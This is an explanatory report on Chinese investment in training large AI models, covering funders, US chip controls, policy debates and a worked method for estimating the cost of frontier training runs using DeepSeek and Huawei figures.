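# How China Invests in Training Large AI Models: Scale, Structure and the Debate over National Coordination

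## What training a large model takes and who pays for it in China

A large model (大模型) is an AI model with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by running very large amounts of text, images or other data through it. ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on one. The best-known Chinese examples are DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen series. Building a large model takes specialised chips, data, electricity and skilled staff. In China, the money comes from large internet companies, start-ups and their investors, public laboratories, central and local government, and state-owned telecom operators. These funders have different aims, and much of the Chinese debate is about which of them should pay for what.

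### From raw text to a working model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Software measures the prediction error and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this batch by batch over trillions of tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has about one trillion parameters, was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), an industry survey by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The result of pretraining is a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly.

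Post-training, which follows pretraining, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task several times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. GRPO, a DeepSeek method that scores each attempt against the average for all attempts at the same problem, has become the most widely used version, according to CAICT. Reinforcement learning needs far less raw text than pretraining, but it needs many problems with checkable answers and a great deal of computing power to generate the attempts.

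Everyday use of a trained model is called inference, and it leaves the parameters fixed. Each answer costs little, but the total cost grows with the number of users. CAICT expected outside customers of Chinese public clouds to process about 2,000 trillion tokens with large models in 2025, up from 114 trillion in 2024. A data centre full of AI chips may therefore be doing no training, in which case its cost is not an investment in training.

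Pretraining and inference draw on the same inputs in different proportions. Pretraining needs thousands of accelerators (AI chips) that constantly exchange results, so a crash on one can hold up the rest. This is hard to manage with Chinese hardware. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, reports that Huawei's Ascend 910B roughly matched Nvidia's older A100 in specifications, but that Huawei's chips crashed frequently and DeepSeek judged the later 910C inadequate for training. Inference is less vulnerable to crashes because separate machines can serve separate users.

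Data needs also change during training, from bulk text in pretraining to smaller, carefully checked sets afterwards. Electricity is a cost throughout. CAICT projects that the power draw of the world's leading clusters will grow about 4.2 times a year over the next three years. China has cheap power, which it needs because, as MERICS notes, Chinese server makers can rival Nvidia's machines only by using significantly more chips and more electricity. Training also requires skilled staff. In 2022, a quarter of the world's elite AI scientists had taken their first degree in China, and the share choosing to work there had reached 28 percent, up from 11 percent three years earlier.

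### Why more computing power has tended to give better models

A model with more parameters can capture more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to capture. Increasing only one soon stops helping, because a large model memorises a small dataset and a small model lacks the capacity to learn everything in a large one. Raising both together takes much more compute, but developers have found that each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the avoidable part of prediction error by roughly the same percentage. They can therefore predict fairly well how much a large run will reduce the error before paying for it, but each further cut of the same percentage costs about ten times as much as the last. Prediction error is only a proxy for useful abilities, which improve less smoothly.

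CAICT doubts that scale alone will bring another leap in the short term. It points to three Chinese models with around a trillion parameters, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group, none of which produced a jump like that of OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. This is decent evidence against simply adding parameters, but weaker evidence against adding compute, since o1's jump came largely from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute. The trillion-parameter models also grew much more in parameters than in training data. Qwen3-Max was trained on about 36 tokens per parameter, compared with about 554 for an earlier Qwen model with 32.5 billion parameters, though the comparison is rough because the two have different designs.

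The companies behave as if compute still matters. DeepSeek's first move after raising money was to build a large data centre, according to a commentator in Huxiu's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), who thinks this refutes the idea that China could reach the frontier cheaply. Some observers had come to that idea in early 2025, when DeepSeek became famous for good results on modest hardware. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

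### The limit on chips

Chinese developers need chips as well as money, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which chips they may buy. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Washington first blocked advanced chips, then the software and machinery for making them, and then the components for building that machinery. In 2023 it extended the controls to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the first thresholds. Since 2025 the US has both tightened and loosened its policy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) records a licence requirement in April 2025 that stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a decision President Trump later overturned, and then approval of the more advanced H200 in January 2026. Nvidia's newer flagship generation, Blackwell, remained restricted. By August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had each received about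 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters story, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese companies had also been renting US chips in data centres abroad, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will serve a data centre giving Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts that threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". Roughly 760 H200s would reach it.

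### Who pays

The largest sums come from the platform companies, internet groups that have hundreds of millions of users and rent out computing power through their cloud businesses. Alibaba runs online shopping and China's leading cloud service and trains the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and trains Hunyuan. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, trains Doubao. In the quarter they reported in August 2026, Alibaba had capital expenditure of 67.7 billion yuan and Tencent 52.8 billion, and both had negative free cash flow, according to Huxiu. Alibaba said it was spending to meet customer demand. It also attributed the increase to rising component prices, swings in its purchasing cycle, and ordinary processors for customers' AI agents, so its capital expenditure is a poor guide to how much it spends on training.

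These companies are private, but Beijing influences how they spend. According to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026), ByteDance raised its 2026 capital expenditure by at least 25 percent and gave a larger share of it to domestic chips, partly to reduce geopolitical risk and partly because Beijing had called for it. In December all three companies were reportedly moving part of their planned 2027 Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers (TechNode, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers*, 2026).

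Independent laboratories rely mainly on investors' money. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of Liang's hedge fund. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, makes the GLM series and sells to government and business customers, and MiniMax is known for consumer apps and video generation. Commercial return is the usual motive, but Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Rhodium Group, a US research firm, reports in its September 2026 study *Examining China’s AI Financing* that the laboratories are also major customers of the platform companies' clouds. Part of the money a laboratory raises therefore becomes a platform company's revenue.

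State laboratories also pay for training, on a smaller scale and for public purposes. The Beijing Academy of AI announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, in 2021, before ChatGPT. It now puts much of its effort into open-source software that lets the same model run on different makers' chips. Individual companies have little reason to fund such shared tools. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei to train an early large language model on Ascend chips, a project that tested domestic hardware. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the open-weight InternLM series. MERICS credits academic and state-backed laboratories as a group with producing much of China's top AI talent and many of its start-ups. Those contributions may be more valuable than the laboratories' models.

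The central government has put most of its money into chips. The third phase of its semiconductor fund, announced in 2024, came to 340 billion yuan, while the national AI investment fund launched in January 2025 started with 60 billion. The motive is strategic independence. Rhodium Group expected state-led investment to stay with chips rather than frontier laboratories. A month later DeepSeek closed a round of nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. One round does not overturn the forecast, particularly as the investor list doesn't show how much of the money was public, but state and private funding are less distinct than they were.

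Many local governments issue compute vouchers to attract companies, jobs and tax revenue to their own cities. The vouchers pay part of a start-up's bill for chips or rented computing power, usually 20 to 50 percent, according to MERICS. Shenzhen, the most generous, offers up to 500 million yuan a year across all companies.

The state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, already own networks and data centres and can rent out computing power alongside them. They also answer to the state as a shareholder. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes how the commissions that hold the government's stakes influence the strategy of state-owned companies through shareholder powers rather than regulatory ones. The operators have also begun to invest in AI laboratories. Registration records from November 2026 list China Mobile and China Telecom, along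 with Tencent and the battery maker CATL, as investors in the partnership behind DeepSeek's Series B round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

With so many possible backers, a large number of organisations tried to train their own models. Chinese commentators call the rush that began in 2023 the hundred-model war (百模大战). Entry was easy because Beijing had shut out the leading Western services, investors were keen, and the US company Meta had published the design of its LLaMA models, which several Chinese start-ups reused. DeepSeek's success then reduced the number of competitors. The start-up 01.AI stopped training new models and sold services based on DeepSeek's, and its rival Baichuan moved into medical AI. By January 2026, CAICT saw markedly fewer companies developing base models.

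Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on the sharing platform Hugging Face since the start of 2025. The count leaves out companies that keep such models private, as the leading US developers do. In October 2026, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported new entrants from other parts of the technology industry, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game studio miHoYo.

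### Who makes policy

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the general direction under the Communist Party's leadership. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) summarises the council's AI+ Guideline of August 2025 as aiming for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These are adoption targets, which a city could meet without training any models. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and in 2025 announced a state guidance fund for critical technologies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and software, and has backed Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing platform. The National Data Administration, which sits under the NDRC, is trying to build a working national market in data. The current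 five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, binds government bodies across the country, and central funds must go first to the projects it names.

Many of the best-known Chinese proposals on large models come from the "Two Sessions", the meetings each March of the National People's Congress, which is the legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Company founders and professors sit in both. *Two Sessions on AI*, Yu's survey of the 2024 meetings, explains that delegates can submit proposals for national policy and get wide press coverage for them. They cannot make policy themselves, because the advisory body only consults and the legislature largely follows Party directives. The texts of the proposals are not public, so outsiders know them from interviews and news reports.

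A proposal is good evidence of what its sponsor wants and which arguments the sponsor thinks will persuade officials in Beijing, but it is a poor guide to what the state will do. A sponsor's own interests can also shape a proposal. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company Qihoo 360, urged government and state-owned companies to work with firms that combine AI and security skills, and Yu remarks that this was perhaps self-serving.

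### Four things people mean by a "basic model"

The Chinese word 基础 means both "basic" and "foundational". It appears in 基础研究 (basic research) and 基础模型 (base model), and the two terms are easily confused in English translation. Calls for the state to "invest in basic models" can refer to any of four things.

Basic research is the search for new algorithms and model designs. It needs researchers, time and moderate amounts of compute, and may produce no usable model. A shared base model is a general-purpose model that many organisations adapt, so its value depends on reliability, documentation and how many people build on it. It need not be the best in the world. A frontier model must be at or near the best, which makes it the most expensive of the four and the quickest to lose value when a competitor releases something better. An industry model is an existing base model adapted to one sector,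 such as steel or medicine, and depends on that sector's data far more than on compute.

The 2024 proposals show how much these differ. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-technology company iFlytek, wanted the state to fund research on algorithms and architecture, but he also called general capabilities the "main battlefield" with the United States and set OpenAI's GPT-4 as the level to reach. His request therefore combined basic research with a frontier model. Zhang Yunquan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked for "sovereign-level foundational large models" (主权级基础大模型), built with the nation's own infrastructure, data and workforce. He complained that the hundred-model war had spread computing power too thin and delayed such models. His proposal is closest to a shared base model, with national control as an extra condition. Zhou wanted specialised models for particular industries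 because he thought China needed more time to catch up in general-purpose ones.

The categories can overlap. DeepSeek trained its R1 model to compete at the frontier, then published the parameters, so 01.AI and others could build services on it. A private company had in effect supplied a shared base model that no one had commissioned. However, outsiders can adapt an open-weight model but cannot recreate it without the training data and code.

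### What an allocator has to decide

A budget means little until the funder, whether a ministry, a city government or a guidance fund, has decided which of the four it is buying. A sum that would keep a research group going for years might not pay for one frontier run, so funders need an estimate of what a run costs, including failed experiments. They also need to know what others already spend. Public money adds little if it is used to duplicate Alibaba's data centres, but the same amount spent on shared software or checked data sets might pay for something no company would fund.

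Policymakers also have to decide who should hold the chips. A city can build its own computing centre, give start-ups vouchers to spend with a supplier of their choice, or leave capacity with the platform companies and operators and rely on the national computing network to share it out. Training data raises a similar choice, complicated by privacy and by owners who don't want to share. Zhang's complaint bears on the most contested decision, which is whether the state should concentrate scarce chips and staff on a few teams, as the whole-nation system would, or let fifteen or more developers keep competing and accept some duplication. Either way, the allocator should write down in advance what result would count as failure, because whoever paid for a data centre or model will see its completion or release as a success.

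## Estimating the cost of a frontier training run in China

Analysts can roughly estimate the cost of pretraining from the size of the model, the amount of training text, the speed of the chips and the hourly price of a chip. Developers of open-weight models often publish the first two, and outsiders can estimate the others well enough to tell a ten-million-dollar proposal from a billion-dollar one. The estimate covers only the final run, not the experiments, staff and equipment behind it, and it assumes chips that Chinese developers may be unable to get.

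### The calculation

For estimating training cost, a model's size means its active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the model into small sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The rest take up memory without adding to the computation for that token.

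Each active parameter needs about six operations per training token. To make a prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did, which adds four. The estimate then takes three steps:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

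Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (operations per second achieved by each chip × 3,600)

Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The second step uses the speed each chip reaches during the actual training run. This is far below the manufacturer's advertised peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The best way to estimate it is from an earlier run of a similar model on similar hardware.

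### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to check its reported GPU time against an estimate of the computation required. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the reported GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip.

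That speed is believable because it is only about 17 percent of the H800's peak. The chip can do almost 2,000 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for much of V3's heavy arithmetic. Outsiders can confirm the parameter count from the published model, but they must rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens and hours.

Pretraining accounted for most of the reported total. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for post-training, which brought the total to 2.788 million. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. The company describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so this figure is an estimate of what the chip time was worth, not an amount it paid.

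### Newer models and larger runs

DeepSeek trained its 2026 models on more than twice as much text as V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the active parameters and training tokens for two of them: Pro, which is larger than V3, and Flash, which is smaller. Applying V3's speed and price to these two models gives the pretraining estimates below, alongside one for a hypothetical run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
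|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (reported hours) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (estimate) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (estimate) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million | $15.7 million |
| Hypothetical large run | – | – | 10²⁷ | 810 million | $1.6 billion |

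The V4 estimates are less certain than V3's figure. The rule of six operations leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained both V4 models on texts of up to a million tokens. The V4 design avoids much of that work, but how much remains is hard to judge from outside the company.

Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is designed to have roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), but its training cost depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. If it activated the same share of its parameters as V4-Pro and trained on as many tokens, pretraining would take about 15 million H800-hours, worth $30 million. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

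A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about 100 times the size of V4-Pro's and 300 times the size of V3's. At V3's speed per chip, 100,000 H800s running without interruption would take 11 months to complete it. But chips fail, and if the cluster were productive only 90 percent of the time, the run would take more than a year. It is also hard to keep 100,000 chips as busy as V3's 2,048, because a fault is more likely at any given moment.

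An error in any one input carries through to the cost estimate. If the chips ran 20 percent slower than V3's and cost 50 percent more per hour, the $1.6 billion estimate would rise to $3 billion. A funder should ask for a range and find out which inputs the applicant measured and which it guessed.

The $2 hourly price is still in use. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), an account of a biology project run largely by AI agents, assumes it and describes it as close to the 2026 median for the project's GPU. Newer chips cost much more. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). At that price, a B300 has to do 3.6 times as much work per hour as a $2 H800, or about 1,230 trillion operations a second, for a training run to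 cost the same.

### What the published figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its cost total excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, but many readers took it for the cost of the whole project. DeepSeek's release of lower-cost models in January 2025 led investors around the world to sell technology shares, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

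Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The final run alone can hardly explain the higher estimates. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 million would buy 100 million chip-hours, and each H800 would have run at less than half a percent of its peak speed. The higher estimates presumably include the purchase of the cluster, or years of research and salaries, so they and DeepSeek's figure can both be right because they cover different expenses.

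Of the omitted costs, those of failed and exploratory runs are the hardest to estimate. V3's pretraining went unusually well, and DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. With V4, it reported "notable instability challenges", with sudden jumps in prediction error. Returning to a saved version discards the training done since, and DeepSeek found that the jumps recurred anyway. One remedy slowed training by about 20 percent while active, so the team used software to activate it only after a jump, which kept the overall slowdown small. An applicant who bases a contingency budget on V3 is likely to set it too low for a model with more than a trillion parameters.

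Developers also test their methods on smaller models first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that before training R1, DeepSeek experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. The published cost of R1 excludes these experiments. It covers 512 H800 chips running for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that relied on reinforcement learning alone, and about 80 more hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare fine-tuning examples. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

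V3's post-training figure is low for a related reason. To teach V3 to reason, DeepSeek trained it partly on answers from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours exclude the hours spent training that model. Post-training made up 0.2 percent of V3's reported hours, and adding R1's hours raises the share to about 5 percent.

The share is probably higher for V4. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks, put each through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. It also trained different specialists for different amounts of reasoning. The pretraining formula does not include the computation used in any of these steps.

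A funder can extend the formula to cover reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes the usual six, so each token in the model's attempts requires about eight operations per active parameter. Grading the attempts may add more computation. For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek uses V4 itself to grade the answers, which requires generating more text. The chips also work less efficiently, since generation speed tends to depend on how fast they can fetch data from memory, as Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports. The applicant has to say how many tokens it expects to generate, but may not know until early experiments show how quickly the model improves.

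The chip-hour figure excludes staff and data. DeepSeek's engineers had to filter machine-generated pages out of V4's web text and collect long scientific papers and technical reports. AI agents are now an additional cost. In the virtual cell project, using DeepSeek's models cost about $3,300 at list price, compared with $4,040 for GPU time. The project was tiny and did not train a large language model, so the ratio may not apply to frontier training runs, but a budget that included only salaries and chips would have missed a large part of the project's costs.

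Some Chinese developers have also saved money through distillation, which means training on answers from more capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at preventing it, and one person familiar with Zhipu's plans told The Business Times that these safeguards had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. A developer that can no longer distill has to pay people to write examples or generate more of its own, so its past costs are a poor guide to what its next model will cost.

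How much a developer must commit depends partly on whether it buys its hardware. In *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026), venture investor Zhou Zhifeng complained that servers once priced at 3 million yuan were selling for 10 million or more. If such a server holds eight chips and runs continuously for four years, the hardware alone costs about 11 yuan per chip-hour ($1.50 at seven yuan to the dollar) at the old price and 36 yuan ($5) at the new one. If the server is busy only half the time, both figures double.

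At the higher price, the 100,000 chips for the hypothetical run would cost 125 billion yuan, nearly twice Alibaba's capital expenditure in the quarter it reported in August 2026. The run would take up about a quarter of the chips' four-year life. The remaining years have value if the owner has other work for the chips. A platform company with a cloud business probably does, but a city with a single project may not.

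### Training on domestic chips

Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* report provides the figures to repeat the V3 calculation for Chinese hardware. Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 1.46 million tokens a second, or 243 per chip. V3's reported hours imply about 1,540 tokens a second for each H800. For models of similar design, the Ascend chips therefore needed roughly six times as many chip-hours to process the same amount of text.

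Processing V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at Huawei's speed would take about 17 million chip-hours, compared with 2.664 million on H800s. The 6,000 chips could do it in about 117 days. For the run to cost the same as on H800s at $2 an hour, Ascend chips would have to cost about 32 cents an hour. These 2025 figures are rough because the chip count is rounded, the models differ in detail, and V3 benefited from 8-bit arithmetic, which that generation of Ascend chips did not support. Even so, a cost estimate based on hourly prices for domestic chips will be several times too low if it doesn't adjust for their speed.

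Huawei's engineers raised training speed from 18.9 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum to 30 percent by changing how the chips exchanged data, managed memory and divided the experts' work. They also used a simulator to compare about 10,000 model designs and picked one that suited the hardware. Together these changes cut the chip-hours needed per token by more than a third. On a V3-sized run, that would save about 10 million chip-hours, worth $3.2 million at 32 cents each. Whether the saving covers the engineers' pay depends on how many models can reuse their work, and a design tuned for Ascend may run less well on other chips.

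Other developers face the same expense. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the engineering time spent adapting models to domestic chips as a cost of China's chip shortage. People in the industry repeatedly told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the international leaders, and one called them "less than H100". These remarks come from conversations at a trade conference, but they agree with MERICS's reporting on Ascend chips.

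Huawei's answer is to link more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips to work as one machine. Yang reports that Huawei showed a 1,024-chip unit at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, with a peak of 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second. That is about 980 trillion per chip, half the peak of an H800.

The estimate depends on the speed the chips would achieve in training, which neither figure gives. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 1.6 billion chip-hours if they reached 17 percent of their peak, as DeepSeek's H800s did, or about 950 million if they reached Huawei's 30 percent. Finishing in a year would require between 13 and 23 full-sized Atlas 950 systems running without interruption. The lower number is optimistic, since Huawei would have to run well over 100,000 new chips as close to their peak speed as 6,000 older ones.

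Linking more chips also raises the cost of a failure. Dong Longfei, an executive at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, told Yang that one broken card in a conventional eight-card server did little harm, whereas one in a large linked system could stop equipment worth more than 100 million yuan. If such a system lasts four years, each idle day wastes at least 68,000 yuan of its purchase price. The system may also draw 400 kilowatts, which requires stronger power supplies, cooling and floors than older Chinese data centres have. Graylin and colleagues call the approach expensive but viable for training. Domestic hardware is therefore a reasonable choice for a funder willing to pay more for independence from US suppliers, but a poor one for a funder that wants the cheapest model.

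### Nvidia chips abroad and the remote-access rule

Because of this gap, Chinese laboratories have gone abroad for their most demanding work. According to Graylin and colleagues, they still do most frontier training on Blackwell-class Nvidia chips, which they access through overseas partners. Southeast Asia has been the main location. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented computing power. Renting let them avoid buying restricted chips and let their engineers keep using software written for Nvidia hardware.

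The US rule of 19 November 2026 puts this arrangement in doubt. Its threshold, equal to about 760 H200s, is low for frontier training; V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the threshold. At V3's training speed per chip, a laboratory with the whole allowance to itself could pretrain another V3 in about five months and a V4-Pro in 14. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than 120 years. Garcia Herrero judges that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

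Splitting the work among several sites would not necessarily avoid the rule. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are counted together if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also applies when an owner later switches existing chips to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, with an exemption for qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

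Supply had started to tighten before the rule. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers in early November to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). After the rule took effect, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026). Some of the region's data centres began looking for American customers instead.

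The B300's rental price fell 7 percent between the end of October and 24 November. The drop is too small and recent to attribute to the rule, but it illustrates a problem in estimating the cost of a Chinese run. If Chinese customers have to leave the market, the international price may fall while the price they face rises. A quotation from a US or Malaysian provider helps with the estimate only if the laboratory can sign the contract.

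Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is an anonymously sourced, worst-case forecast, and a week or so after the rule there was no actual delay to measure. Zhipu had already missed its planned November date for GLM-5.5 and had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

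A longer gap raises costs that the formula does not include. The laboratory pays its staff for twice as long per release, and its existing model has to compete against newer ones in the meantime. It could keep to its schedule by training a smaller model, which would be less capable, or by using domestic chips for part of the work, which would require more chips and engineering.

When chips are scarce, it is more useful to start from the number of chips available and calculate how much training they allow. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August. At V3's speed, that many chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, enough for five pretraining runs the size of V4-Pro's but only about 5 percent of what the hypothetical large run would need. More money would not close that gap unless it could buy more chips.

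### Common errors in both directions

Using total parameters instead of active ones is the easiest way to greatly overestimate the cost of a training run. This error multiplies the estimate for V3 by 18 and the estimate for V4-Pro by 33. Estimates are also too high when they assign the full cost of a cluster to one model, even though the chips will later train others. Analysts who add up the costs of several models can also count a shared base model more than once, since V3's pretraining is part of the cost of both V3 and R1.

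Estimates based on older models can also be too high, because methods improve. By the formula, V4-Flash needed about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat that of V3.2, a later, improved version of V3, on most benchmarks. A funder that wants a reliable shared model should therefore estimate the current cost of reaching the required standard. A funder that wants a frontier model benefits less from these savings, because competitors use them to build better models.

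Using a chip's advertised peak speed has the opposite effect, and would have made the estimate for V3 nearly six times too low. Even a careful simulation tends to underestimate training time. Huawei's simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2, because it assumed that the chips would share work evenly and never wait longer than necessary for memory.

Accounts of finished projects can also understate the cost. The virtual cell researchers counted the hours their GPUs were working, but a customer who reserves a machine usually pays for idle time too. They also had no central log for some early training jobs, which they estimated would add about 6 percent to the total. A large developer with many teams and years of experiments behind a model may find it much harder to reconstruct what it spent.

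A funder can check the main estimate early in a training run. DeepSeek's cluster processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days when training V3, so measuring its speed over the first week would have shown whether the run could finish on time and within budget. A grant or contract can require this measurement and release the rest of the money only if the result is close to the plan.

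## Adding up what China invests

Published totals for Chinese AI investment range from $12.4 billion for 2025 to $139 billion for 2026, mostly because analysts counted different things. The smaller total covers private investment and the larger one covers forecast spending on chips, servers and data centres, but neither measures spending on training.

A funder who wants to know what others already pay for needs to list each payer separately and record how much of its money has been announced, committed or spent. Announced money is only planned, committed money is what backers have promised to a fund, and spent money has already bought chips, buildings or shares.

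### Where the $139 billion comes from

In November, articles such as Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* spread the forecast that Chinese AI investment would double in 2026. Six days before that article, Stan found the same numbers in a New York Times story and traced them to Rhodium Group's September study. The November articles therefore repeat a single estimate without confirming it.

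Based on the stated spending plans of the large platform companies and telecom operators, Rhodium Group estimates that investment will reach 932 billion yuan in 2026, up 103 percent from an implied 459 billion or so in 2025. It expects a further 39 percent rise in 2027, to about 1.3 trillion yuan. Its sample has 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecom operators; the laboratories Zhipu and MiniMax; and four independent data-centre operators. ByteDance is not in the sample, but Rhodium Group names ByteDance's enlarged plan as the biggest contributor to growth in 2026, so the total must include it.

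ByteDance is also the hardest company to check, because it is not listed. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* puts its planned capital expenditure at up to $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan. If all of that fell in 2026, ByteDance would account for half the forecast. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year, and at the same pace would spend 416 billion over the full year. Together with ByteDance's 470 billion, that would leave an implausibly small amount, less than 50 billion yuan, for Huawei, the three operators and everyone else. Rhodium Group probably assumed less for ByteDance, or counted only the companies' AI-related spending.

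The credit-rating agency Moody's produced similar figures. It put capital expenditure by China's leading technology companies at about $65 billion in 2025 and forecast $140 billion to $165 billion a year for 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026). The agreement makes both forecasts slightly more credible, though they probably rest on many of the same company plans.

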